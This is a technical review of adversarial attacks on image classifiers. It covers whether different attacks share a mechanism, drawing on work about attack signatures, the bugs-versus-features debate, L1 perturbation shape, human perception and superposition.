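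A defender doesn't normally have the clean image, so Souri and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct it. Subtracting the reconstruction from the attacked image gives an estimate of the perturbation. With this estimate, accuracy was again 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and 85.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. *PRAT* (2023) studies the same task with 13 attacks and more than 180,000 attacked images.

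### What a signature consists of

In *Uncovering Distortion Differences*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which patterns could reveal an attack. PGD moves each pixel value in steps of a fixed size, so its changes cluster at a few values, while HopSkipJump's changes follow a smooth bell-shaped curve. ZOO updates a few pixel values at a time and leaves scattered bright dots. The Square attack starts with vertical stripes and covers them with squares.

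Carlini-Wagner concentrates its changes on the object. In a photograph of a horse, 96.4% of its perturbation was inside a box around the animal, compared with 79.5% for Boundary and 69.3% for ZOO.

Most of these patterns come directly from the attack's code. If PGD runs twice from the clean image, with steps of 2/255 in the first run and 3/255 in the second, all changes are multiples of the run's step size, except where pixel values reach the limit. A histogram could tell the runs apart even if every pixel value had moved in the same direction in both. That difference would not show that changing the step size had revealed a new weakness in the network.

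Wang and colleagues found the same thing with real attacks. They compared the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with a version that uses estimated gradients and another that starts from a random, already misclassified image. All three minimise the same objective against the same network, but a classifier told their images apart with 96.03% accuracy. Accuracy was 97.62% between ZOO and the estimated-gradient version, which differ mainly in whether they update all pixel values together or a few at a time.

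These classifiers saw only the attacked images, so their accuracy is surprisingly high compared with the 57.55% that Souri and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used a single source model and fewer settings. The size of the perturbations may also have helped, because the version with estimated gradients made larger changes than the original version.

A recognisable signature therefore shows that two procedures leave different traces, but those traces may not help fool the network. Reversing the sign of a random half of the perturbations before training the classifier would be one way to test this. Reversal keeps the step sizes, dots and blocks but removes most of the harmful effect. If the classifier identified the attacks just as accurately, its accuracy would not depend on which way the perturbations push the network.

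Souri and colleagues offer evidence from inside the network. For each attack, they calculated how sensitive the loss on the attacked images is to each filter's weights, compared with that filter's usual sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, PGD, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner and the patch mostly affected the final layers, DeepFool mostly affected the earlier ones, and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner affected almost all layers.

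These profiles are more relevant to mechanism than step sizes are. But DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss for 100 steps, so part of the difference may come from how far each attack went. Comparing DeepFool with a PGD run stopped at the same loss would separate this effect from a difference in mechanism.

### Can different attackers leave the same perturbation?

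Different attackers can also produce identical perturbations, which limits attribution. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what it believes about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants to achieve. The paper proves that for linear models, an observed attack doesn't determine these three things. Even if we know two of them, we can generally choose the third to make the same perturbation optimal.

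In the three-pixel example, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 1 who knows that the gradient is (5, 1, −1) adds (+1, +1, −1). Another attacker has an L2 budget of √3 and wrongly believes that the gradient is (1, 1, −1). The best change for this attacker is also (+1, +1, −1). The distance between the two attacked images is zero, but the attackers differ in both their knowledge and their budgets.

Choi and colleagues experimented with searching for an attacker that would reproduce a set of observed attacks. For linear models, they usually found one that reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, but it was often nothing like the real attacker. They also scored how well the search recovered the attacker's limits, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the starting guess. On synthetic data, this score fell from 1.00 with two input values to 0.07 with 16, even with extra information about the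 form of those limits.

Attacks on curved models reveal more because the models' gradients change from one input to the next, so each attack adds a new constraint. For polynomial models on synthetic data, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's limits and goals almost perfectly, but the attacker's beliefs remained hard to recover. With 12 input values, the score for beliefs stayed at about 0.5 whether they observed 100 attacks or 5,000.

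Deep networks are also curved, so the result for linear models may be too pessimistic for them, but Choi and colleagues did not test any deep networks. They also assumed that the defender knows the general form of the attacker, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

Identifying the wrong attacker can still be useful. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the attacker inferred for a linear model had almost none of the real attacker's beliefs, but training against it gave 95% to 97% of the benefit of training against the real one. It may be enough for a defender to group attacks by what they do to the model, without knowing their procedures.

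Perturbations also carry information about the network they were made for. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer properties of that network from adversarial examples, such as its architecture, filter size, activation function and number of zero weights. If each attack's examples come from a different network, a classifier that appears to recognise the attacks could instead be recognising the networks.

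### Clusters of face perturbations

The cluster test in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* separated some gradient attacks from the others, although the paper concludes that gradient attacks are similar. Four of the seven clusters each consisted entirely or almost entirely of one attack: FGSM, PGD, MIM, or TIM. MIM and TIM are variants of BIM. MIM adds momentum to the steps, and TIM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts. The other three clusters mixed BIM with RFGSM, which takes a random step first, and DIM, which randomly resizes the image during the attack.

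BIM and PGD ended up in separate clusters, although PGD is BIM with a random start. The clusters may therefore reflect starting noise or other settings more than any property of the face-recognition network. Most of the perturbations probably didn't fool that network. At 5/255, the study's standard budget, none of the seven attacks succeeded on more than 1.72% of images.

The same study contains another test of similarity. A detector trained on FGSM faces recognised 99.9% of PGD faces as adversarial, and one trained on PGD faces recognised 99.4% of FGSM faces. By this test the two attacks are closely related, but the clustering separated them completely.

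Detectors don't reliably show whether two attacks belong to the same family either, because the result can depend on which attack the detector was trained on. The detector trained on PGD recognised only 6.8% of TIM faces, while the one trained on TIM recognised 85.8% of PGD faces. The result also depends on perturbation size. A detector trained on FGSM at 10/255 recognised every FGSM face at that size, but 66.2% at 5/255 and 0.8% at 3/255. These faces all came from the same attack, so a detector's failure to recognise an attack does not show that it belongs to another family.

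### Families defined by procedure

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks by their parts, without using the images. It splits well-known attacks into six interchangeable components. Three determine the direction of each step: the loss, an optional saliency map that reweights the gradient, and the norm. The other three determine how the attack moves: whether it starts from a random point, whether it rewrites the pixel values so they can't leave the valid range (a change of variables), and which optimiser it uses.

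| Attack | Loss | Saliency map | Norm | Random start | Change of variables | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Cross-entropy | None | L∞ | No | No | Plain gradient steps |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | None | L∞ | Yes | No | Plain gradient steps |
| DeepFool | None | DeepFool's | L2 | No | No | Plain gradient steps |
| FAB | None | DeepFool's | L2 | No | No | Steps with a pull back towards the clean image |
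| Carlini-Wagner | Its own | None | L2 | No | Yes | Adam |

Combining four losses, three saliency maps, three norms, four optimisers, and two choices each for the random start and the change of variables gives 576 attacks, of which eight were known and 568 were new. The new attacks don't necessarily make a network fail in new ways, since they all take their directions from the network's gradients.

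Counting the components in which two attacks differ gives a definition of family that doesn't depend on the network or the image, and anyone who applies it to the same code will get the same answer. BIM and PGD differ in one component, as do DeepFool and FAB. BIM differs from DeepFool in three components and from Carlini-Wagner in four. The count is crude because adding a random start counts as much as replacing L∞ with L2. It also leaves out the number of steps, so FGSM and BIM would count as the same attack.

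Attacks that differ in one component can perform almost identically. On MNIST, BIM and PGD needed L∞ budgets of 0.28 and 0.29 to push accuracy below 1%, and the accuracy curves of DeepFool and FAB nearly coincided. But the same component can matter much more in another combination. Under an L0 limit, the random start that distinguishes PGD from BIM uses up most of the budget at once because it changes so many pixel values.

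An attack's performance also depends heavily on the network. In one comparison on MNIST, the ten best attacks against an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against an adversarially trained one. Families based on success rates would therefore change with the network, as the groups in Puccetti and colleagues' study did.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured success and computing time, not the angles between perturbations, but their design would suit the distance test well. A researcher could change one component of an attack at a time and measure the cosine between the perturbations produced before and after the change. The comparison of PGD with its own variants, which covers step counts and step sizes, would then also cover losses, norms and optimisers.

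## Can perturbations of the same size exploit different weaknesses?

Perturbations from different restarts of PGD can point in unrelated directions, even though the same procedure produced them. Two perturbations can also stay within the same size budget and fool the same network by exploiting different weaknesses. The clearest example comes from a dispute that began in 2019 over whether adversarial examples are "bugs" or "features".

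If adversarial examples are bugs, a perturbation exploits a flaw in one trained network, such as an irregularity in its decision boundary left by overfitting (learning accidents of the training images). If they are features, it exploits patterns that help classify images but that people don't notice. A perturbation that exploits such patterns should also affect other networks that have learned them.

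### Training on mislabelled attacked images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget:

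$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture scores +0.1 on average in cat photographs and −0.1 in dog photographs. The texture is useful for telling the two apart, but it isn't robust if an attacker can shift its score by 0.5 in either direction. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish useful features that are robust from those that aren't, because both lower the loss.

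To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, the next class in the list).
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Relabel the image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

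The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. A picture of a cat might have the label "dog", with only a tiny perturbation connecting the picture to that label.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

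Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more informative because relying on the visible content there would give wrong answers. A network that learned to call cat shapes "dog" would misclassify every clean cat. The new network must therefore have learned from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that help classify clean images.

The random-target result is weaker evidence because faint traces of visible features evidently leaked into the perturbations. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this figure with 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet result, so the leak may matter more than the comparison suggests. With fixed-rule targets, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance.

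*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed, mislabelled images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those images with those wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concludes that the labels contain information about the first network, and that the original experiment is another case of this. That doesn't fully explain the fixed-rule result, because those labels don't depend on any network, so anything the new network learns about the first one must come from the perturbations.

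It is less clear how useful the features are outside this setting. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same experiment to biomedical images. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, and described them as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

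### A perturbation that fools only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build perturbations without useful features. Ordinary PGD could hardly avoid them. If it tries to turn a dog into an aeroplane, the gradient may well make the image bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, and other networks will have learned that too. Nakkiran's attack adds a penalty for fooling other networks:

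1. Train the network to be attacked, f, and ten others with the same architecture but different random starting weights.
2. At the current image, compute the gradient of f's loss for the target class t.
3. Compute the average gradient of the ten other networks' loss for the correct class y.
4. Add the two gradients and move every pixel value by 2/255 against the sign of the sum.
5. Project back into the budget of 8/255, and repeat for ten steps in all.

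The attack therefore minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The first term is small when f chooses the target class, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the correct answer. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that the attack had not used, and used them to repeat the fixed-rule experiment.

| Attack | Success on source model | Transfer to a new network | Clean accuracy after training on its images |
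|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Constructed, L∞ budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Constructed, L2 budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The constructed perturbations fool their source model almost as often as PGD's do, but they have practically no effect on a new network, which also learns nothing useful from them. The 2.5% accuracy is below chance because the network trained on them learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels. It assigned 75.9% of clean test images to the next class in the list, following the fixed rule used to label its training images.

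Both L∞ attacks have the same budget of 8/255 and the same step size. If both change most pixel values by nearly the full budget, as sign-based attacks usually do, each ends up at an L1 distance of about 96.4 from the clean image, so the first row of a distance table would look the same for both.

Nakkiran did not report the pairwise distance or the cosine between the two perturbations, and both would be hard to interpret. Suppose that only 2% of the squared length of a PGD perturbation lies in directions that affect other networks, and that the construction removes just this part. The cosine between the two perturbations would then be √0.98, or about 0.99. Two full-budget perturbations with that cosine are about 1 apart in L1, so they would count as the same attack under a distance test. In practice, the penalty also changes the path of the search, so the two attacks could end far apart.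 But PGD runs with different restarts can also end far apart, so a large distance would not show that the construction had found a different weakness.

The transfer and retraining results show a difference. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the results from both sides of the dispute on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary PGD images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed-rule targets, while training on constructed images gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

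They also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at 16/255. The PGD images kept their target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the constructed images, 85.7% of which went back to the correct label. The constructed perturbations were therefore still fragile at twice Nakkiran's budget.

### What the dispute settled

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing the bugs in a network would therefore not make it robust. They also welcomed Nakkiran's result as evidence for a link between transfer and features. In their original paper, the source model's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that learned best from the mislabelled images. Nakkiran's perturbations, which do not transfer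 to other networks or help them learn, fit the same trend.

Engstrom and colleagues also make a less secure claim in their reply, that networks trained on their fixed-rule images follow the features in the perturbation more than the visible content. Nakkiran's figures support this for PGD with an L2 budget, where the network gave 33.2% of clean test images their correct label and 27.3% the next class in the list. With an L∞ budget the order reverses, with 23.7% given the correct label and 40.4% the next class. How much a network learns from PGD's perturbations therefore depends on the settings, even though the procedure is nearly the same.

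Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. But a ResNet18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer for almost every test image after changes of just 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so memorisation was the likely cause.

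Both kinds of weakness therefore exist. These experiments don't rule out other causes, such as superposition (storing more features than there are neurons), which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes.

### How often does ordinary PGD exploit each weakness?

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort ordinary PGD perturbations into the two kinds. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output, compared with how much that output typically differs between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the output about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it barely changes the output. The table gives the share of successful PGD perturbations that scored below 0.10, which we can take as bugs.

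| CIFAR-10 network | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Sharpness-aware training | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |

PGD with a budget of 8/255 almost never exploits a bug in the ordinary network, but more than a third of its successes against the adversarially trained network exploit bugs. Nakkiran's construction shows that perturbations of this size can exploit bugs in ordinary networks too. PGD rarely finds such perturbations, probably because features shared by many networks dominate the gradient.

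The second row is the best evidence that these are separate weaknesses, because sharpness-aware training reduced one but not the other. This method favors weights that can be changed slightly with little increase in loss. It reduced the share of bugs at small budgets, but the average L∞ change needed to disturb useful features stayed at 0.013, the same as after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

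The score would wrongly count exploiting a predictive feature as a bug if the attacked network had learned that feature but none of its four copies had. Crawford and colleagues expect real perturbations to lie on a spectrum between the two kinds, so the percentages depend on where they set the cutoff.

### The same L1 size in a different shape

An attacker has more freedom under an L1 budget than under an L∞ budget. With an L1 budget of 4 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker could change four pixel values from 0 to 1 or all 3,072 by about 0.0013. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tests how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values.

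Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat kept the L1 budget fixed at 4 for small images and 20 for ImageNet. They then capped the change to any one pixel value, at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran three existing attacks, APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1, under both limits at once. For each attack and network, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough. At the chosen caps, the median combination kept 97% of its success, while its largest pixel change fell by 80%. Effective support, the squared L1 size divided by the squared L2 size, rose by 177%. A perturbation that changes n values equally and leaves the rest alone has an effective support of n. Effective support equals d times the square of the evenness measure used earlier.

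A capped attack might look more spread out only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, the researchers took each successful capped perturbation, measured its L1 size, and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget.

| Attack and data | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
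| APGD-L1, CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| SLIDE, CIFAR-10 | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| APGD-L1, ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| SLIDE, ImageNet | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

The uncapped attacks succeeded on 97% to nearly 100% of these images. Perturbations of the same L1 size can therefore have very different shapes and still fool the same network.

The study doesn't report distances between the capped and uncapped perturbations, but we can estimate them roughly for APGD-L1 on ImageNet. Suppose each perturbation changes its pixel values by equal amounts. The uncapped one changes 215 values, and the capped one changes the same 215 in the same directions, plus 1,555 others. If their L1 sizes are equal, the distance between them is 2 × (1 − 215/1,770), or 1.76 times that size, and their cosine is 0.35. If they had no pixel values in common, the distance would be 2 times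 the size. The two attacks would look very different by distance in both cases.

That wouldn't show that the attacks exploit different weaknesses. The capped and uncapped attacks follow the gradients of the same network, and the researchers did not test transfer or internal features. As with attack signatures, the shape may reflect the attack's limits more than the cause of the mistake. L1 size measures the total amount of change, so two attacks with the same L1 size may have little else in common, or may use the same gradient in different ways.

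Success rates also depend on how well the attack algorithm searches. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap on pixel changes and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that would have worked. The difference in success rates is therefore not evidence about what large pixel changes can do.

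Results varied more on adversarially trained networks. On an XCiT network trained against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 kept less than 95% of its uncapped success under every cap tested, while SLIDE kept at least 95% with a cap of 64/255. Whether an L1 attack needs concentrated changes therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the network.

The capped images also scored as closer to the originals on two perceptual distances, LPIPS and DISTS, both calculated with neural networks. These are the figures for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

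| Attack and cap | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Change in LPIPS | Change in DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 89.4% | 85.5% | −68% | −62% |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.6% | 83.7% | −26% | −18% |
| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 90.1% | 88.6% | −38% | −33% |

The reductions remained when the researchers compared only images on which both versions succeeded. However, they gave both versions the same L1 budget without matching the sizes of the finished perturbations, so smaller perturbations may explain part of the reductions. They also did not ask people whether the capped changes were harder to see.

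### Equal distances and human perception

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small L0, L2 or L∞ distance guarantees that two images look alike to people. In three experiments with 399 participants in total, some people labelled clean images, others labelled ordinary adversarial images, and others labelled images altered to mislead both people and the network. The two altered sets were at similar or equal distances from the clean images.

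| Distance from clean | Clean images | Ordinary adversarial images | Images meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, exactly 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often people chose the correct label. In the L0 experiment, a researcher edited the misleading digits by hand, and a few well-placed pixels were enough to turn one digit into another. In the other two experiments, an algorithm made the image's structure either more similar to the original or less similar while keeping the distance or budget fixed.

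These distances are fairly large. An L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the 1.74 of a full-budget perturbation at 8/255, and an attacker held to smaller distances might not be able to mislead people. Still, the results show that images equally far from the original can affect a viewer very differently.

Images don't have to be a small distance apart to look alike, either. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images. These images look much like the originals, but nearly all their pixel values have changed, and their L2 distance from the originals is at least 15.83.

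### Distant images that keep their label

Distance is also an unreliable guide to how a perturbation affects a network. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by lowering the loss for the correct class while keeping the image at least a given L2 distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still correctly labelled every such image at a distance of about 16, with nearly full confidence, although many looked like coloured noise. A full-budget FGSM perturbation at 8/255 can change the label at only about a ninth of that distance.

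Borji then showed the images to a second network, a separately trained VGG-11, which recognised 48.5% of them. When random noise of the same L2 size replaced each perturbation, the VGG-11's accuracy fell to about 15%. The original perturbations were therefore harmless to the first network but harmful to the second, and random noise of the same size harmed the second even more. A pilot study with five people supports the gap between the ResNet-18 and human viewers, but is too small to compare the two kinds of perturbation.

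*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* reports a sharper contrast on ImageNet. With changes of 80 on the 0–255 scale, Inception-v3 kept the correct label on about 65% to 91% of images, depending on the attack, while three other networks recognised fewer than 5% of the same images.

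## What other evidence can show that two attacks share a mechanism?

The distance between two perturbations doesn't explain why either one works. Their direction is more informative when a theory of why attacks work predicts it in advance. If two attacks with different procedures both produce the predicted perturbation, they may well exploit the same weakness. "Mechanism" here mostly means the features inside the network that an attack uses. The most detailed predictions about these features come from work on superposition, which occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

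### How superposition predicts a perturbation

A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If it stores three features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses another. Storing more features than neurons in this way is called superposition. The resulting interference does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that the interference adds up. In the small networks studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

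Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which perturbation interference should produce. A three-class example adapted from theirs shows the idea. The input has three values, one per class, and the correct label is the class with the largest value. The network compresses the input into a point h in two dimensions:

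$$h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3, \qquad v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad v_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1).$$

The score of each class is the inner product of its direction with h. An attacker who wants to change the label from class 2 to class 1 has to raise the difference between their scores, which works out as

$$\text{score}_1 - \text{score}_2 = (v_1 - v_2) \cdot h = x_1 - x_2 + \sqrt{2}\,x_3.$$

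Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to the three coefficients, (1, −1, √2). The third value is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. It has the largest effect on the difference only because v₃ overlaps with the other two directions.

The network correctly assigns the input (0.5, 0.6, 0) to class 2. The best perturbation of L2 size 0.06 changes the input to about (0.53, 0.57, 0.042). This raises the score difference from −0.1 to +0.02, so the network outputs class 1, even though the input value for class 2 is still the largest. A perturbation of the same size that changed only the first two values would leave the difference at −0.015 and the label correct.

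If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, the third value would raise both scores equally, and the predicted perturbation would be (1, −1, 0). Its cosine with the earlier prediction is 0.71. Both networks represent three features in two dimensions, so the attack depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

The general formula is

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the scores of the original and the target class.

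### Does PGD find the predicted perturbation?

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task, with three times as many classes as dimensions, and attacked them using PGD with an L2 budget. Researchers who repeated the experiments in 2026 also collected random perturbations that changed the label. The table gives the cosine similarity between each kind of perturbation and the prediction.

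| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, original experiment | PGD, replication | Successful random perturbations, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

These high cosines are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The networks are linear, so the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. In the replication, PGD matched the prediction even in networks with a separate dimension for every class, where it mostly failed to change the label. A cosine near 1 therefore confirms that PGD finds the best direction, but not that superposition makes that direction harmful.

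Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. More classes also make the task harder, but that can't explain most of the drop, because accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions and 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions. The replication found the same trend, though some of its figures differed by up to 19 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues also constrained one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's input values, as the theory predicts.

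The prediction doesn't depend on the attack's procedure, so different attacks can all be compared with it. In the 90-class network, the cosine with the prediction was 0.97 for PGD. It was 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for the Square attack, neither of which uses the network's gradients. If the remaining parts of their perturbations are unrelated, SPSA and Square have a cosine of only about 0.43 with each other, so comparing them directly would understate what they share. The baseline for the 0.55 is the 0.21 of successful random perturbations rather than 0, because any perturbation that works in a linear network has to point partly along the gradient.

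The theory also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks whose internal directions overlap in the same pattern. The predicted perturbation depends only on these overlaps, so rotating all the directions together doesn't change it. In the toy networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data led separately trained networks to arrange their directions similarly.

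### Image classifiers

In real image classifiers, nobody knows all the features in advance. Stevinson and colleagues therefore treated the classes as features. They added a narrow layer just before the output, which forced the class directions to overlap. For each perturbation, they computed one profile across the classes inside the narrow layer and another in the input. They then correlated the two profiles, leaving out the original and target classes.

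On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, the average correlation for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. ResNet-50 and a third architecture showed the same pattern. The predicted structure was clear when the researchers forced strong overlap but weak when each class could have its own dimension. Some ordinary networks must have some overlap, such as a ResNet-18 that represents ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions.

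The overlap had little effect on how vulnerable the transformers were. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that reduced capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But reducing the overlap barely improved accuracy under attack, which suggests that overlapping class directions are not the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter. In a 2025 version of the experiment, which added the narrow layer to an already trained network, robustness relative to clean accuracy did fall as the layer narrowed.

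Superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability either. The 2025 version included a network that adds two whole numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, stored at right angles to one another, yet PGD fooled it with perturbations made of those same frequencies. The researchers also built perturbations directly from the frequencies, without gradients, and these worked at an L2 size of 0.22, compared with 0.17 for PGD and 6.20 for a uniform change. Building a successful attack from a proposed mechanism is good evidence that the mechanism is real, and it doesn't require a second attack for comparison.

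### Does resistance to attack reduce superposition?

If superposition causes vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tested the link in both directions, using toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 neurons. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose too, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, an ordinary network had twice the average interference of a robust one.

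The paper couldn't test whether reducing superposition protects real networks, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a ResNet18. It instead compared existing ResNet18 networks with different levels of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which the paper interprets as a sign of less superposition. This supports an effect of robustness on superposition, provided that nothing else made the activity easier to reconstruct.

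Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent effect with a different measure. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity. The number of effective features is then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four features with equal shares count as 4 effective features, but if one has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, they count as only about 2.6.

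By this measure, adversarial training reduced superposition in small networks and on difficult tasks but increased it in large networks and on easy tasks. The number of effective features generally rose on two-class tasks, at most doubling, and generally fell on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. But size could outweigh difficulty. Among networks with one hidden layer, the smallest lost effective features even with two classes, and the largest gained them even with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep layers.

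These results count against the idea that a robust network must have less superposition. They don't refute the interference theory, because the measure shows how evenly activity spreads over features, not how much the features' directions overlap. A network could gain features and still lose the overlaps that attackers exploit. Bereska and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy and leave the causal question open. So an attack's failure after adversarial training doesn't show that the attack relied on superposition.

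### From layer to layer

Researchers can also compare how two attacks affect the network's internal layers, which doesn't require a theory that predicts the perturbation. Two perturbations can be far apart in pixels and still have the same effect on a later layer, because each layer discards some differences. Suppose a neuron averages four pixel values. The perturbations (+1, +1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, +1, +1) are at right angles, but each raises the average by 0.5, so anything the network computes from that neuron's output alone is the same for both.

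The same happens on a larger scale whenever a network compresses an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while a standard ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in the last layer before its output. If the network were linear over the range of the perturbations, at least 2,560 dimensions of pixel changes would have no effect on that layer. Perturbations that differ only in those dimensions would produce identical activations there.

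*Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) found that FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images produced similar activity in the early layers of a VGG16 network and less similar activity in deeper ones. To compare the attacks, Chen and colleagues linked each attack's images that produced similar activity in a layer, then checked whether the other attacks gave the same links.

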